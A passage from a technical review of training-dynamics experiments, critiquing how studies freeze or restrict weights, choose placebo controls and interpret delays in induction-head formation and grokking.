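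In both LoRA studies, the learning rate was chosen separately for each condition. This is fair for comparing final accuracy, but it would confound a measurement of delay, because changing the learning rate shifts the transition time regardless of what is frozen.

### Induction heads with frozen queries and keys

In 2025, researchers compared a standard transformer with three restricted versions, Frozen-QK, Frozen-MLP and MixiT, to find out what attention and feed-forward layers each contribute.

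Frozen-QK keeps every head's query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. Frozen-MLP does the same with the feed-forward layers. MixiT goes further than Frozen-QK by replacing each head's attention with a fixed random pattern that is the same for every input, which makes it a clamp on the attention pattern rather than a freeze.

A two-layer Frozen-QK network solved a retrieval task by forming the usual two-head induction circuit, even though its query and key weights were frozen at random values. This is surprising because an induction head finds its target by comparing queries with keys.

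The score that decides how strongly position i attends to position j shows how this is possible:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

The freeze fixes the matrices W_Q and W_K but not x, the list of numbers at each position. Training can still change the embeddings and what the first layer writes into the residual stream, so it can adjust x until the fixed matrices give high scores in the right places. Singh and colleagues found that a new second layer needs time to learn which directions a finished first layer writes to. In Frozen-QK, the first layer presumably adapts instead, by writing to directions that the second layer's random matrices happen to compare.

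The researchers also proved that a single layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. The proof assumes the layer can have as many heads as necessary, and it does not cover how long training takes.

If a circuit still forms when the weights that produce attention patterns are frozen, the network can build that circuit without changing those weights. The patterns may still matter. For example, MixiT, whose attention patterns cannot respond to the input, cannot form induction heads.

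A test of pure memorisation gives the counts:

| Network | Trainable weights | Accuracy | Bits stored per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

Frozen-QK and MixiT differ by only 384 weights, which come from MixiT's extra position embeddings. They memorise about equally well, but only Frozen-QK can form induction heads. Losing trainable weights cannot explain this, because both models lost nearly the same number. The difference in forming induction heads must come from whether attention responds to the input.

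Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK are not matched by parameter count. Frozen-MLP has about 395,500 frozen weights, six times the roughly 66,000 in Frozen-QK. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward layers do most of the memorising, which is reasonable as a statement about whole components. Per weight, however, freezing the queries and keys reduced accuracy more, by 0.47 points per thousand frozen weights compared with 0.20 for the feed-forward layers. Freezing a random sixth of the feed-forward weights would have given a matched comparison.

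The last column of the table corrects for parameter count by dividing by the number of trainable weights, rather than by matching the networks. If harm were proportional to the number of frozen weights, all four networks would store the same number of bits per trainable weight. The amounts differ, and the true differences may be larger, because the standard network memorised everything it was given and might have been able to store more.

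These results compare performance at the end of training. Frozen-QK may form its induction heads later than a standard transformer, and a delay could be easy to miss when measured in wall-clock time. On one collection of web text, Frozen-QK processed 1,267 training examples per second against 1,023 for the standard network, because frozen matrices need less computation. If its induction heads formed 24% later in steps, they would still appear after the same amount of time as the standard network's.

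### Freezing two groups of neurons in a robot's controller

A robotics experiment from 2026 used matching to compare two parts of the same network. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, to wiggle (turn on the spot) and to bob up and down, one after another, for up to 50 cycles. Its controller had two hidden layers of 150 neurons. At each switch of behaviour, the researchers measured how much each neuron's activity had changed and grouped neurons that tended to be active at the same time.

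The largest group of neurons in each layer was also the most stable. The researchers called it the "self" subnetwork, because they took a sense of self to be whatever persists as skills are gained and lost. They called the remaining neurons the "task" subnetwork. At a switch, the task neurons changed by about 17 percentage points more than the self neurons.

The researchers then froze one subnetwork or the other while the robot learned its next behaviour. In each layer, they froze the same number of neurons in both conditions, set by the smaller of the two groups, and fixed all the weights leading into them. Matching only the total number of neurons could have left very different numbers of weights frozen in the two conditions, because a first-layer neuron has 48 inputs and a second-layer neuron has 150.

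Each run with the self neurons frozen was paired with a run that had the task neurons frozen and shared its random seed, starting network and behaviour to be learned. Over 594 pairs, the robot adapted slightly better with the self neurons frozen. The median advantage was 1.6% of the 400-million-step evaluation window, or about 6 million steps if the figure measures time. When the researchers resampled the pairs many times, the advantage kept its direction in 92.7% of the resamples, a little short of the usual standard for significance. A comparison based on ranks gave over 99%. Many pairs came from successive cycles of the same training run, so they provide less evidence than 594 independent experiments.

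A more basic problem is that the two freezes fixed the same number of weights but probably prevented different amounts of learning. The researchers had selected the self neurons for changing little when the behaviour changes. Freezing neurons that would hardly have changed anyway should do little harm, whether or not they represent anything like a self.

A second intervention partly answers this objection. The researchers replaced the neurons' weights with random ones of the same overall scale instead of freezing them. Damaging the self neurons this way did more harm than damaging the task neurons, with a median difference of 0.6% over 504 pairs. Neurons that did nothing would be harmless both to freeze and to damage. Together, the two results suggest that the self neurons do something useful that rarely needs relearning, although both effects are small.

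### What else a placebo can match

Each matching criterion holds one thing fixed and leaves others free:

| Criterion | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | How many weights stop learning | How much each weight controls and would have changed |
| Layer | Position in the computation | Size and function of the component |
| Weight norm | Overall scale of the weights | What the weights compute |
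| Size of the normal update | How far the weights would have moved | Whether that movement served the circuit |
| Loss increase caused | Total harm to performance | How much of the harm comes from losing the circuit |

Parameter count and layer are the easiest properties to match because the researcher can match them before training. Matching both at once is also easy, since components of one kind in the same layer usually have the same shape. But heads in the same layer can differ greatly. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed random heads from trained language models, taking as many from each layer as the real intervention did, and repeated this with eight more random draws. The results for OLMo 1B had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, but for Pythia 1B the control's effect depended mostly on which heads were drawn.

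The norm of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. It matters most when an intervention changes weights, as in the robot experiment's random replacements. *DV-Lens* (2026) describes edits to language models' weights, each paired with a random edit that had the same norm overall and in every column of the matrix. The real edits succeeded in 30.82% of cases and the random ones in 3.13%, so the size of the change alone does not explain why the real edits worked, although each had only one random control.

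Matching the norm adds little for a freeze from step 0, because heads in the same layer start with nearly equal norms. Later in training, the norm can be misleading. If every weight in a head's query matrix doubles and every weight in its key matrix halves, the head's attention scores and output stay the same. But if the two matrices had equal norms before the change, the sum of their squared weights becomes 2.1 times as large.

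The size of the normal update is how far the component's weights move in an untouched run during the period of the planned freeze:

size of update = ‖w(end) − w(start)‖

The freeze prevents this movement, which the robot experiment did not match. Two sets with the same number of weights can move by very different amounts, even under Adam. Over 10,000 steps, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves about 10,000 times the learning rate. A weight whose gradient changes sign at random ends up about 100 times the learning rate from where it started, because most of its steps cancel out.

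Matching on the update also has weaknesses. If the target moves a lot because the circuit is forming there, other components that move equally far may belong to the same circuit, and a researcher would have to exclude those first. Distance also ignores direction. *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) studies the weight change that makes a generative model copy particular training examples, and compares it with two placebos, a random change of equal norm and a change the model made while learning other examples. Copying stayed below half a percent with both. The second placebo is more realistic, because training rarely moves weights in a random direction.

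### Why matching on loss can hide the effect

None of these criteria guarantees equal harm, and matching on harm directly has its own problem. The researcher would freeze many candidate components in turn, record how much each freeze raises the loss, and choose a placebo that raises it as much as freezing the target does. But freezing the target may raise the loss partly by delaying the circuit, which is the effect under study.

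Suppose freezing the target does general harm that raises the average loss by 0.04 and delays the circuit by 1,000 steps, and that interfering with the target's specific role delays the circuit by another 2,000 steps. If every 1,000 steps of delay raise the average loss by a further 0.02, the 3,000-step delay adds 0.06, and the loss rises by 0.10 in total.

A placebo has no specific role, so it has to do more general harm than the target to reach the same 0.10. Its general harm is 0.067, which delays the circuit by about 1,670 steps, and that delay adds the other 0.033. Subtracting the placebo's delay from the target's leaves 1,330 steps, a third less than the true specific effect of 2,000.

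The error grows with the circuit's share of the loss. In the two-weight model, the loss depends only on the product ab, so the circuit always forms when the loss falls to ⅛. Two interventions with identical loss curves therefore have identical transition times. A comparison with a placebo matched on the whole loss curve would show no specific effect, even if the circuit depended entirely on the target.

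Frankle and colleagues avoided this problem by raising the number of random weights until accuracy matched, then reporting that number instead of accuracy as the outcome. In a freezing experiment, the outcome is the delay in the circuit's formation, so the loss used for matching should not depend on the circuit. For induction heads, a researcher could measure this loss only at positions where the current token has not appeared before, since an induction head has nothing to copy there. This would still miss any general harm that shows up only on repeated text.

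Matching on the full loss can still support a positive result. If the circuit lowers the loss, as in the example, the bias shrinks the difference between target and placebo. A clearly longer delay from the target than from a placebo with the same total loss increase is then strong evidence that the target has a specific role, but finding no difference would be weak evidence either way.

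## Restricting training to chosen directions, with random directions as the placebo

Instead of freezing some weights, a researcher can let every weight change but restrict how the weights move together. In a network with two weights, if both must change by the same amount, they can move only along the diagonal, which is a single direction. Several independent directions span a subspace. The natural placebo for a chosen subspace is a random one with the same number of dimensions. The two may still restrict training to different degrees, just as freezing equal numbers of weights can.

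### Weakening the gradient outside a learned subspace

In February 2026, the researcher behind the 108-run learning-rate sweep also tested such a restriction. Two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights learned addition, subtraction, multiplication or a² + b², all modulo 97. Without the restriction, the networks grokked after about 2,000 to 3,700 steps.

The researcher first trained a network normally and recorded the path of its attention weights. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of points, supplied the 16 main directions of that path. The first direction alone accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation. In a second run, the network trained normally for 500 steps, long enough to memorise its training data. From then on, the researcher replaced the gradient g at every step with

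g∥ + (1 − s) · g⊥

where g∥ is the part of g inside the 16-dimensional subspace, g⊥ is the rest, and s is the dose. The placebo used the same formula with 16 random directions.

| Dose s | 16 learned directions | 16 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.5 | Delay that grows with the dose | Shift of under 50 steps |
| 0.75 | Delay of 600 to 800 steps (20–25%) on all four tasks | Shift of under 50 steps |
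| 1 | None of 12 runs grokked (three seeds per task) | No grokking |

### Which motion does grokking need?

The researcher concluded that grokking needs motion both along the learned subspace and orthogonal to it (at right angles), but the formula tests only the second claim. At every dose, the network receives g∥ in full and loses part of g⊥, so a delay can only mean that it needed something in g⊥. Testing whether it needs the learned directions would require the opposite formula, (1 − s) · g∥ + g⊥.

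At s = 1, even the second conclusion is nearly trivial, because g⊥ then covers all but 16 of 290,000 directions. Random subspaces also stop grokking at this dose, so results at the full dose are not evidence that the learned subspace is special. The evidence for that comes from the partial doses, where only the learned subspace caused a delay.

### How little a random subspace holds

A random subspace with k of n dimensions contains, on average, k/n of a gradient's squared length. For 16 of 290,000 dimensions, that is √(16/290,000), or 0.7%, of its length. With g∥ this small, the formula reduces to

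g∥ + (1 − s) · g⊥ ≈ (1 − s) · g

so the placebo shrinks the whole gradient by almost the same factor, which Adam cancels after a short adjustment at any dose below 1. That makes the random arm closer to a sham than to a placebo, since it does almost no harm.

This argument holds only if AdamW acts after the projection. The formula is written for the gradient, which is AdamW's input, and the results also suggest this order. If the researcher had applied the projection to AdamW's finished step, random directions at s = 0.75 would have slowed training to about a quarter of its normal speed, delaying a transition due at step 3,200 until after step 11,000. The observed shift was under 50 steps. A sudden fourfold cut in gradients of otherwise constant size sets training back by the equivalent of about 80 ordinary steps while AdamW adjusts, and weight decay continues at full strength during that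 time, so a shift of a few dozen steps is roughly what we would expect if AdamW cancels the cut.

The learned subspace probably holds far more of the gradient than a random one, because the network moved mostly along it in the first run. Suppose it holds 10% of the squared length. At s = 0.75, g⊥ shrinks to a quarter of its length and a sixteenth of its squared length, which raises the share of the learned directions from 10% to 64%. AdamW then restores the steps to nearly their normal size, but they now point much more along the path of the earlier run. This could delay grokking by itself. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, attributes the leading direction of such paths mainly to memorisation, since it accounts for most of the movement but none of the ability to generalise.

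The two arms therefore differ in which directions they favour and in how strongly they distort the gradient. Either difference could explain why only one caused a delay.

Even at the full dose, AdamW can move the weights outside the chosen subspace. If a subspace contains only the direction (1, 0.1), every projected gradient is a multiple of it. But AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, which turns a steady gradient of (1, 0.1) into a step of about (1, 1), outside the subspace. Weight decay also continues, and at the settings used here a weight that gets no gradient keeps only 5% of its value after 3,000 steps. Some of the failures at s = 1 may come from this decay.

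### A placebo with the same distortion

A better placebo would distort the gradient as much as the learned subspace does, but in an unrelated direction. At each step, the researcher would measure q, the share of the gradient's squared length inside the learned subspace, and replace g∥ with

q · g + √(q(1 − q)) · ‖g‖ · r

where r is a random direction orthogonal to g, with length 1. This substitute has the same length as g∥ and makes the same angle with g. It differs only in which way it leans. The direction r should change no faster than the lean of the real g∥ does, because a lean that changes at every step would average out. If this placebo delayed grokking as long as the learned subspace does, the distortion would be enough to explain the result.

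Another placebo could use the main directions from a training run without weight decay. Such a network memorises the same data but doesn't grok, so using its directions would test whether any strong pull towards memorising causes the same delay.

The researcher could also apply the formula to AdamW's finished step, where the dose would actually shrink the update. With random directions, the entire network would then move at a fraction 1 − s of its normal speed, and any delay in grokking would directly measure general harm. The learned arm would move equally slowly outside the subspace but at full speed inside it. If grokking depends only on motion outside the subspace, both arms should grok equally late. If motion inside it helps, the learned arm should grok sooner than the random arm.

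### When three random directions did as well as chosen ones

Projecting the gradient and projecting the step can give different answers, as Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, found two months after the first experiment. Xu restricted only the attention weights (131,072 of them) and let the rest of the network train normally. The chosen directions were the three leading ones in recent training, and the random ones were new at every step. These are the mean transition times on addition, with three seeds each:

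| Movement allowed in attention | Gradient projected | Finished step projected |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 3,358 | 3,342 |
| All but 3 chosen | 3,300 | 2,758 |
| All but 3 random | 3,358 | 3,417 |
| Only 3 chosen | 1,525 | 1,683 |
| Only 3 random | 1,425 | 1,467 |

The second row shows the arm missing from the February experiment. Removing the leading directions from the gradient did not delay grokking. This is evidence against the idea that grokking needs motion along them, though Xu removed three directions instead of 16, and only in attention. Removing them from the finished step made grokking 1.21 times faster. Xu considers this speed-up an artefact, because AdamW's running averages still contained the removed directions.

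In the last two rows, allowing only three directions made the network grok about twice as fast, and random directions worked as well as chosen ones. Xu concludes that the small number of directions matters, not which directions they are. But three random directions out of 131,072 contain only about 0.5% of the length of a step, so keeping only three random directions of the finished step almost completely froze attention. That run amounts to a freeze that made the network grok about 1,900 steps earlier. A run with attention completely frozen would show whether the three directions contribute anything. If it grokked just as early, the speed-up would come from stopping attention from learning normally, perhaps because that learning mostly helps the network memorise.

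By the same arithmetic, projecting out three random directions removes almost nothing, so the third row serves as a placebo. Its result is within 75 steps of the control, so the projection procedure itself has little effect.

### Partial doses with few placebos

Xu had also applied the February formula, with a single seed, to networks that learn several operations at once. With two operations, weakening g⊥ by 1% delayed the transition for addition from step 14,100 to step 18,100, and weakening it by 7% delayed it to step 42,600. At 10%, 15% and 25%, the network did not grok within 50,000 steps, but at 50% it grokked at step 36,900. Xu suggests that a strong restriction pushes the network onto a different route to the solution.

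In this setting, timing varied across untouched seeds with a standard deviation of about 2,600 steps, so the delay at 1% could be chance. The delays at 5% and 7% are too long to be chance, but they have no matching placebo because Xu tried random directions only at 25%, and saw no effect there. For the learned directions at 25%, Xu's text reports a delay of 70% to 140%, but the table lists a failure.

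The curve is also uneven with three operations, where the average delay was 62% at a dose of 2% but 43% at 5%. The untouched baseline is uncertain too, because addition appears at step 30,500 in one table and at 25,600 in another with the same seed and weight decay.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extended the projection to two tasks outside arithmetic but did not test a random subspace. On SCAN, where the network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the network trained with the projection grokked at about step 28,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for untouched runs. On a task that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, it grokked at about step 4,500 instead of 2,900. Untouched networks with three different seeds grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 at the same learning rate, so this delay is well within the ordinary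 variation between seeds.

### A subspace computed before training

In all of these experiments, the chosen directions came from training. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) instead computed a subspace from the task before training. They hypothesized that a network spends the long delay before grokking searching for this subspace.

The main task was to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 of these, and applying one after another always gives one of the 120. A network with one hidden layer took two permutations as input and was trained to output the result, using 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. Its embedding gives each permutation a list of numbers, so the values at any one position in these lists, taken across all permutations, form a point in a 120-dimensional space.

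The mathematics of groups divides that space into blocks, much as Fourier analysis divides a signal into frequencies. For modular addition, a block is the sine and cosine of a single frequency. For permutations, the projector onto a block is

P = (d/120) · Σ χ(g) · R(g)

where the sum runs over all 120 rearrangements g. R(g) is the matrix that shows how g moves every other rearrangement, χ(g) is a number that follows from the multiplication table, and d is the block's size. A block of size 4 takes up 4² = 16 of the 120 dimensions.

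Some blocks cannot support the task. The "sign" block, for example, records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, so it cannot distinguish the 60 even rearrangements from one another, or the 60 odd ones. Jeong and colleagues proved that the symmetry of the task rules out every subspace except whole blocks and their combinations. The smallest of these subspaces that can distinguish all 120 rearrangements have 16 dimensions, and there are exactly two.

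| Intervention on the embeddings | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Median grokking step of 64,050 over 20 seeds |
| Restrict them to the computed subspace at every step | Median of 150 |
| Project them onto it once, before training | 240 to 270 |
| Restrict them to a random subspace of the same size | Never fits the training data |
| Limit them to 48 or fewer dimensions, left free to form | No speed-up |
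| Restrict them to half a block | Never groks |
| Restrict them to the 16 main directions of a trained network | Groks, then stalls at 97% accuracy |

The drop from 64,050 steps to 150 is large, but the intervention gives the network part of the answer, which should produce some speed-up under almost any account of grokking. The controls show that having fewer dimensions is not enough to explain the drop, and neither is having part of the right block. The random restriction is less useful as a control because, like random directions at s = 1, it prevents learning altogether and leaves no transition time to compare.

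### Rotating the starting weights

Jeong and colleagues ran a gentler version of the experiment with a better placebo. They rotated the starting embeddings so that a chosen share of their squared length lay in the computed subspace, then trained normally. This share, the alignment α₀, is the dose. A random start has an alignment of 16/120, or 0.133. For the placebo, they rotated the embeddings towards a random subspace of the same size, using the same doses and seeds. Both rotations kept the length of the embeddings and concentrated it equally in their target subspaces, so the placebo matched the amount of distortion as well as the number of dimensions.

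The placebo had no detectable effect at any dose. On logarithmic scales, the slope of grokking step against alignment was +0.07 for the placebo, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.18. For the computed subspace, the slope was between −2.4 and −2.6 in eight settings with different gradient noise and weight decay. At a slope of −2.5, doubling the alignment divides the number of steps before grokking by about 5.7.

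Jeong and colleagues also intervened during training, with a sham control in which they resumed a run from step 5,000 without changing it. This reproduced the original run exactly, while rotating the embeddings towards the computed subspace at the same step cut the delay by a factor of 2.2. The same rotation at step 30,000 cut it by a factor of 1.4. They take this to mean that an earlier intervention helps more, as would be expected of a search. However, a run that would normally grok at step 64,050 has about 59,000 steps left at step 5,000 and 34,000 at step 30,000. The rotations shortened this remaining time by factors of about 2.4 and 2.2, so a constant speed-up fits the results almost as well.

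Rotating the embeddings away from the computed subspace did not lengthen the delay before grokking, and training undid the change within 1,400 steps. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge they cannot explain this. If alignment alone set the timing, lower alignment should have delayed grokking further.

### What the predicted 63,158 steps refers to

Before seeing any data, Jeong and colleagues registered five possible formulas for how the grokking step τ depends on α₀. The one they expected was

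τ = t₀ + C · α₀^(−p)

with three constants to estimate. It follows if alignment grows faster the larger it already is. For example, if alignment grows in proportion to α^(1+p), the time it needs to reach a threshold α* is proportional to

α₀^(−p) − α*^(−p)

and the threshold term becomes part of t₀. Growth in simple proportion to α would give a logarithm instead, as in the early plateau of the two-weight model, and a logarithmic formula was among the four alternatives.

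The expected formula fitted best. Jeong and colleagues also tested it by estimating its constants from the rotated runs alone, none of which had started at the ordinary alignment of 0.133, and extrapolating to that value. The predicted value was 63,158 steps, 1.4% below the untouched runs' median of 64,050. The other four formulas were off by at least 29%.

The formula was fixed in advance, but the number 63,158 was not, because it depends on constants estimated from the rotated runs. The close agreement is also partly luck. Untouched runs grokked between steps 27,600 and 160,500, a spread wide enough that the median of 20 runs would typically shift by more than 10% with new seeds. The constants also vary with the seeds, and the exponent p was 3.2 with one set and 4.4 with another.

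### Why a number is a stronger test than a rising curve

If an intervention had no effect, an untouched run and runs at three doses would still finish in order of dose one time in 24, so this ordering is modest evidence against pure chance. It does little to rule out general harm, which also tends to grow with the dose. With head starts, the ordering does equally little to show why they help, because a larger share of the answer should help more under almost any explanation.

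Predicting the size of an effect can distinguish explanations that agree on its direction. In the two-weight model, slowing one needed component to a quarter of its normal rate doubles the transition time, while slowing the whole network by the same factor quadruples it. Measuring the transition time at a single dose can therefore distinguish the two cases if chance variation is small enough.

Predicting beforehand matters because a formula with three adjustable constants can fit many curves, so a researcher who chooses the formula after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits. Registering the candidate formulas removes some of that freedom, and predicting a point left out of the fit tests whether the chosen formula holds beyond the data used to fit it.

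An exact prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if every rival explanation implies the same number. Jeong and colleagues also removed every block that distinguishes all the rearrangements from both the embeddings and the output weights. They calculated that the network would then get exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, and it did with all ten seeds. But a network that can distinguish only even rearrangements from odd ones has to fail in this way, whatever it does during the delay. Jeong and colleagues recognise that the match confirms their calculation of what the network can still distinguish, and that the evidence for a search comes from the timing experiments.

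## Slowing one circuit that competes with another

Jeong and colleagues had to estimate the constants in their timing formula from runs of the same network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) instead used the statistics of the training data to derive how fast an induction head forms. In a separate experiment, they slowed its formation. Their network can also solve its task by memorising, and if it memorises first, the induction head never forms. Slowing the head may therefore prevent it from forming, not just delay it.

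### Two ways to predict a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose there are three states, and a network has read

A B C A B A B B A

One way to predict the next state is to count what followed A earlier, which was B all three times. Adding 1 to every count, so that unseen transitions keep some probability, gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 67%. An induction head can do this by averaging over all earlier occurrences of the current state, and the method works for chains that were never in the training data.

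The network can instead memorise the training chains. If every training sequence comes from one of two chains, one where A usually leads to B and one where A usually leads to C, the network can recognise which chain a sequence comes from and recall that chain's probabilities. This takes fewer observations but fails on a chain that wasn't in the training data.

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head and one feed-forward block per layer, on sequences of up to 256 states. The sequences came from K chains with ten states each, whose probabilities were drawn at random before training and kept fixed. Every network starts by predicting from how common each state is in the sequence. It then memorises the chains if K is below about 94, or abruptly forms an induction head if K is above that. They count the head as formed if the average share of layer 2's attention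 that goes to positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state exceeds 0.45 at any point in 10,000 training steps.

"At any point" matters because the head is often temporary. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the network forms the head first and memorises later, and the head then fades. The network can therefore still memorise above 94 chains, so a lack of capacity can't explain the threshold. Gibson and colleagues explain it as a race between forming the head and memorising. The head takes about the same time to form for any number of chains above the threshold, while memorising takes longer with more chains.

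### Two small biases that start the induction head

To calculate the formation time, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a few parameters and found that two dominate. The parameter δ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β is how strongly the second layer matches the current state to what the first layer has written.

If the loss depended only on the product βδ, this would be the two-weight model again, and both parameters would barely move at first. But weak correlations in the data give each parameter a push of its own:

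dβ/dt ≈ I · H_N / 3N

dδ/dt ≈ F₁ / 3N

Here N is the sequence length and H_N is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is close to ln N + 0.58. I and F₁ are constants that depend on how the chains are drawn. F₁ measures how much more likely than chance a chain is to be in the same state two steps later. It is positive because some states in a random chain tend to follow themselves, and with ten states F₁ is 9/110, or about 0.08. I is positive because the states that often follow the current state have slightly more copies of the current state among their predecessors. This correlation weakens as 1/i at position i, and summing it along the sequence gives H_N.

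Both pushes happen to point towards the induction head, so the network drifts steadily off its plateau. Once β and δ are around 1, the loss drops sharply.

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by removing one of the pushes. After generating each sequence, they resampled its second-to-last state at random, which sets F₁ to zero but keeps the longer-range statistics. According to the theory, β should still grow in proportion to time, but δ can now grow only through β, at a rate proportional to t, so it should grow as t². Both predictions held in the reduced network. The growth of β also serves as a control within the same run, because if resampling had just made the data harder to learn from, β should have grown more slowly too.

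The theory also predicts that the formation time grows with sequence length in proportion to N/H_N, because β grows faster than δ and mostly sets the time. Going from 256 to 1,024 states should multiply the formation time by 3.3, not 4. The measured times matched this prediction in the reduced network and in a fuller two-layer transformer, both trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale gradients as Adam does.

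The law does not extend to the standard network, which produced the threshold of 94 and uses both rotary position encoding and AdamW. The law fails with rotary encoding, which marks positions by rotating queries and keys. With AdamW, the formation time no longer depends on sequence length. This is unsurprising because the length enters through the size of the gradients, which AdamW largely cancels. The experiments on the threshold therefore test the idea of a race but not this formula.

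### Slowing the head and speeding up memorisation

To slow only the induction head, Gibson and colleagues changed how gradients pass through the first layer's attention to the previous state. If A is the attention weight from one position to the position before it, they replaced it with

w · A + (1 − w) · A_fixed

where A_fixed is the same number, treated as a constant when the program computes gradients. The two terms add up to A, so the network's output is the same as before, but only a fraction w of the gradient gets through.

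The experiment used one dose, w = 1/10, with four seeds, and the threshold roughly doubled. Training also ran ten times as long, to give a slow head time to form. The longer training makes the result more convincing, because a longer run has more chances to pass 0.45, which can only lower the measured threshold.

In a complementary experiment, also with four seeds, a learned signal for each chain, added to the input of the second feed-forward block, identified which chain a sequence came from. The network no longer had to recognise the chain, so it memorised faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

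| Intervention | Threshold | Effect on the induction head at large K | Effect on memorising at small K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 94 | – | – |
| Gradient through previous-state attention cut to a tenth | About 2 times higher | Forms later | None |
| Chain's identity supplied | About 10 times higher | None | Faster |

The last two columns come from a separate check with plain SGD. Gibson and colleagues present the results of this check as learning curves and do not state the size of the changes.

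An earlier theory gives a rough idea of how large these effects might be. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer transformer that could either memorise the labels of K items or find the right label in its input. They found that memorisation time grew as K to the power 0.7, and they put the threshold at the K where memorising takes as long as forming the competing solution. From this they predicted that the threshold would grow with input length to the power 1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41. If the exponent of 0.7 also applies to Markov chains, a doubled threshold means that the induction head took 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as long to form. A tenfold rise in the threshold means that memorising became about five times faster.

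A factor of 1.6 is small for a tenfold cut. In the two-weight model, slowing one of two needed components tenfold multiplies the transition time by √10, or about 3.2. The effect may be smaller here because the transition time depends mostly on β, which this intervention does not slow directly.

The optimiser also affects the dose. The threshold experiments presumably used AdamW, and the intervention acts on the gradient instead of the step. If a weight received all of its gradient through previous-state attention, AdamW would cancel the cut within a few dozen steps at these settings. But the first layer's query and key matrices also receive gradients through attention to every other position, and the intervention leaves those at full strength. It therefore changes the balance between the gradients, and the real dose is probably weaker than the nominal 1/10.

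The intervention may also push attention towards or away from the previous state. Attention weights at each position must sum to 1, so a gradient that pushes equally towards all positions normally cancels out. Cutting the gradient at one position prevents this cancellation and can leave a net push. Some of the shift in the threshold could come from this push rather than from slower learning.

### When a longer delay becomes a failure

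Gibson and colleagues describe the race with a simple formula. The network's prediction is a weighted average of its two circuits' predictions:

prediction = θ · (memorising circuit) + (1 − θ) · (induction circuit)

Training raises θ whenever the memorising circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the induction circuit does. The same weights also scale the gradients, so at θ = 0.9 the induction circuit receives only a tenth of the gradient it would get on its own. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would have been better in the end.

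This changes what a dose-response curve looks like. Suppose the time to memorise grows as K^0.7, the two circuits tie at K = 94, and slowing the target lengthens the head's formation time as m^(−½). The head still forms as long as

m > (94/K)^1.4

and below that value it never does.

| Number of chains | Lowest m at which the head forms | Formation time at that m, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
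| 120 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 5.2 |

With 120 chains, a slowdown of about 20% is enough to prevent the head from ever forming. A researcher who froze a component in that network and never saw an induction head might conclude that the head needs the component, even though almost any mild general harm would have had the same effect. With 1,000 chains, the delay could grow to several times the normal formation time before the head stopped forming at all, which leaves room to measure a dose-response curve. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but delays are safer to measure far from the threshold.

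### Seeds that split into two groups

Close to the threshold, which circuit wins depends on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 seeds at K = 94. The head formed early in some runs and had not formed after 50,000 steps in others, with hardly any in between. Nguyen and Reddy found the same split across about 250 seeds of their one-layer network. Their theory attributes it to the starting weights. Formation time grows exponentially as the starting strength of the matching step falls, multiplying by 2.7 for each drop of 1. A modest spread in starting weights therefore produces a wide spread in formation times, with a long tail of slow runs in which memorisation overtakes the head.

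The average transition time is not very informative for such runs because, as in the Alchemy experiments, counting a failed run's transition time as the full length of the run makes the mean depend mostly on how often runs fail. Suppose successful runs form the head at step 3,000 and failed runs count as 50,000. If the share of successful runs falls from a half to a quarter, the mean rises by almost 12,000 steps, even though successful runs still form the head at step 3,000.

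Leaving out the failed runs creates the opposite error. Suppose four seeds would form the head at steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 without competition, but memorisation wins at step 4,500. Three succeed, at step 3,000 on average. If an intervention makes every head take 60% longer to form, only the fastest seed still succeeds, at step 3,200, so the average among successful runs rises by only 7%.

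*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) recommends analysing the probability of success separately from the performance of the successful runs. It also warns that a single seed, or the mean of a few, usually lands near the most common outcome, which makes a gradual change in the probability of success look like a jump. For a freezing experiment, this means reporting both the share of runs in which the circuit forms and the transition times of those runs, from which competition may have removed the slowest. Detecting a fall in that share from a half to a quarter with 80% probability takes about 55 seeds in each arm.

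Gibson and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the threshold as the outcome. For each seed, they searched for the value of K at which the head starts to form by repeatedly halving the range. Each seed gives one threshold, which can shift gradually even though the outcome at any fixed K is all or nothing. Four seeds are therefore more defensible here than in a comparison of success rates at a single K, at least for shifts as large as twofold and tenfold.

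### What the experiments rule out without a placebo

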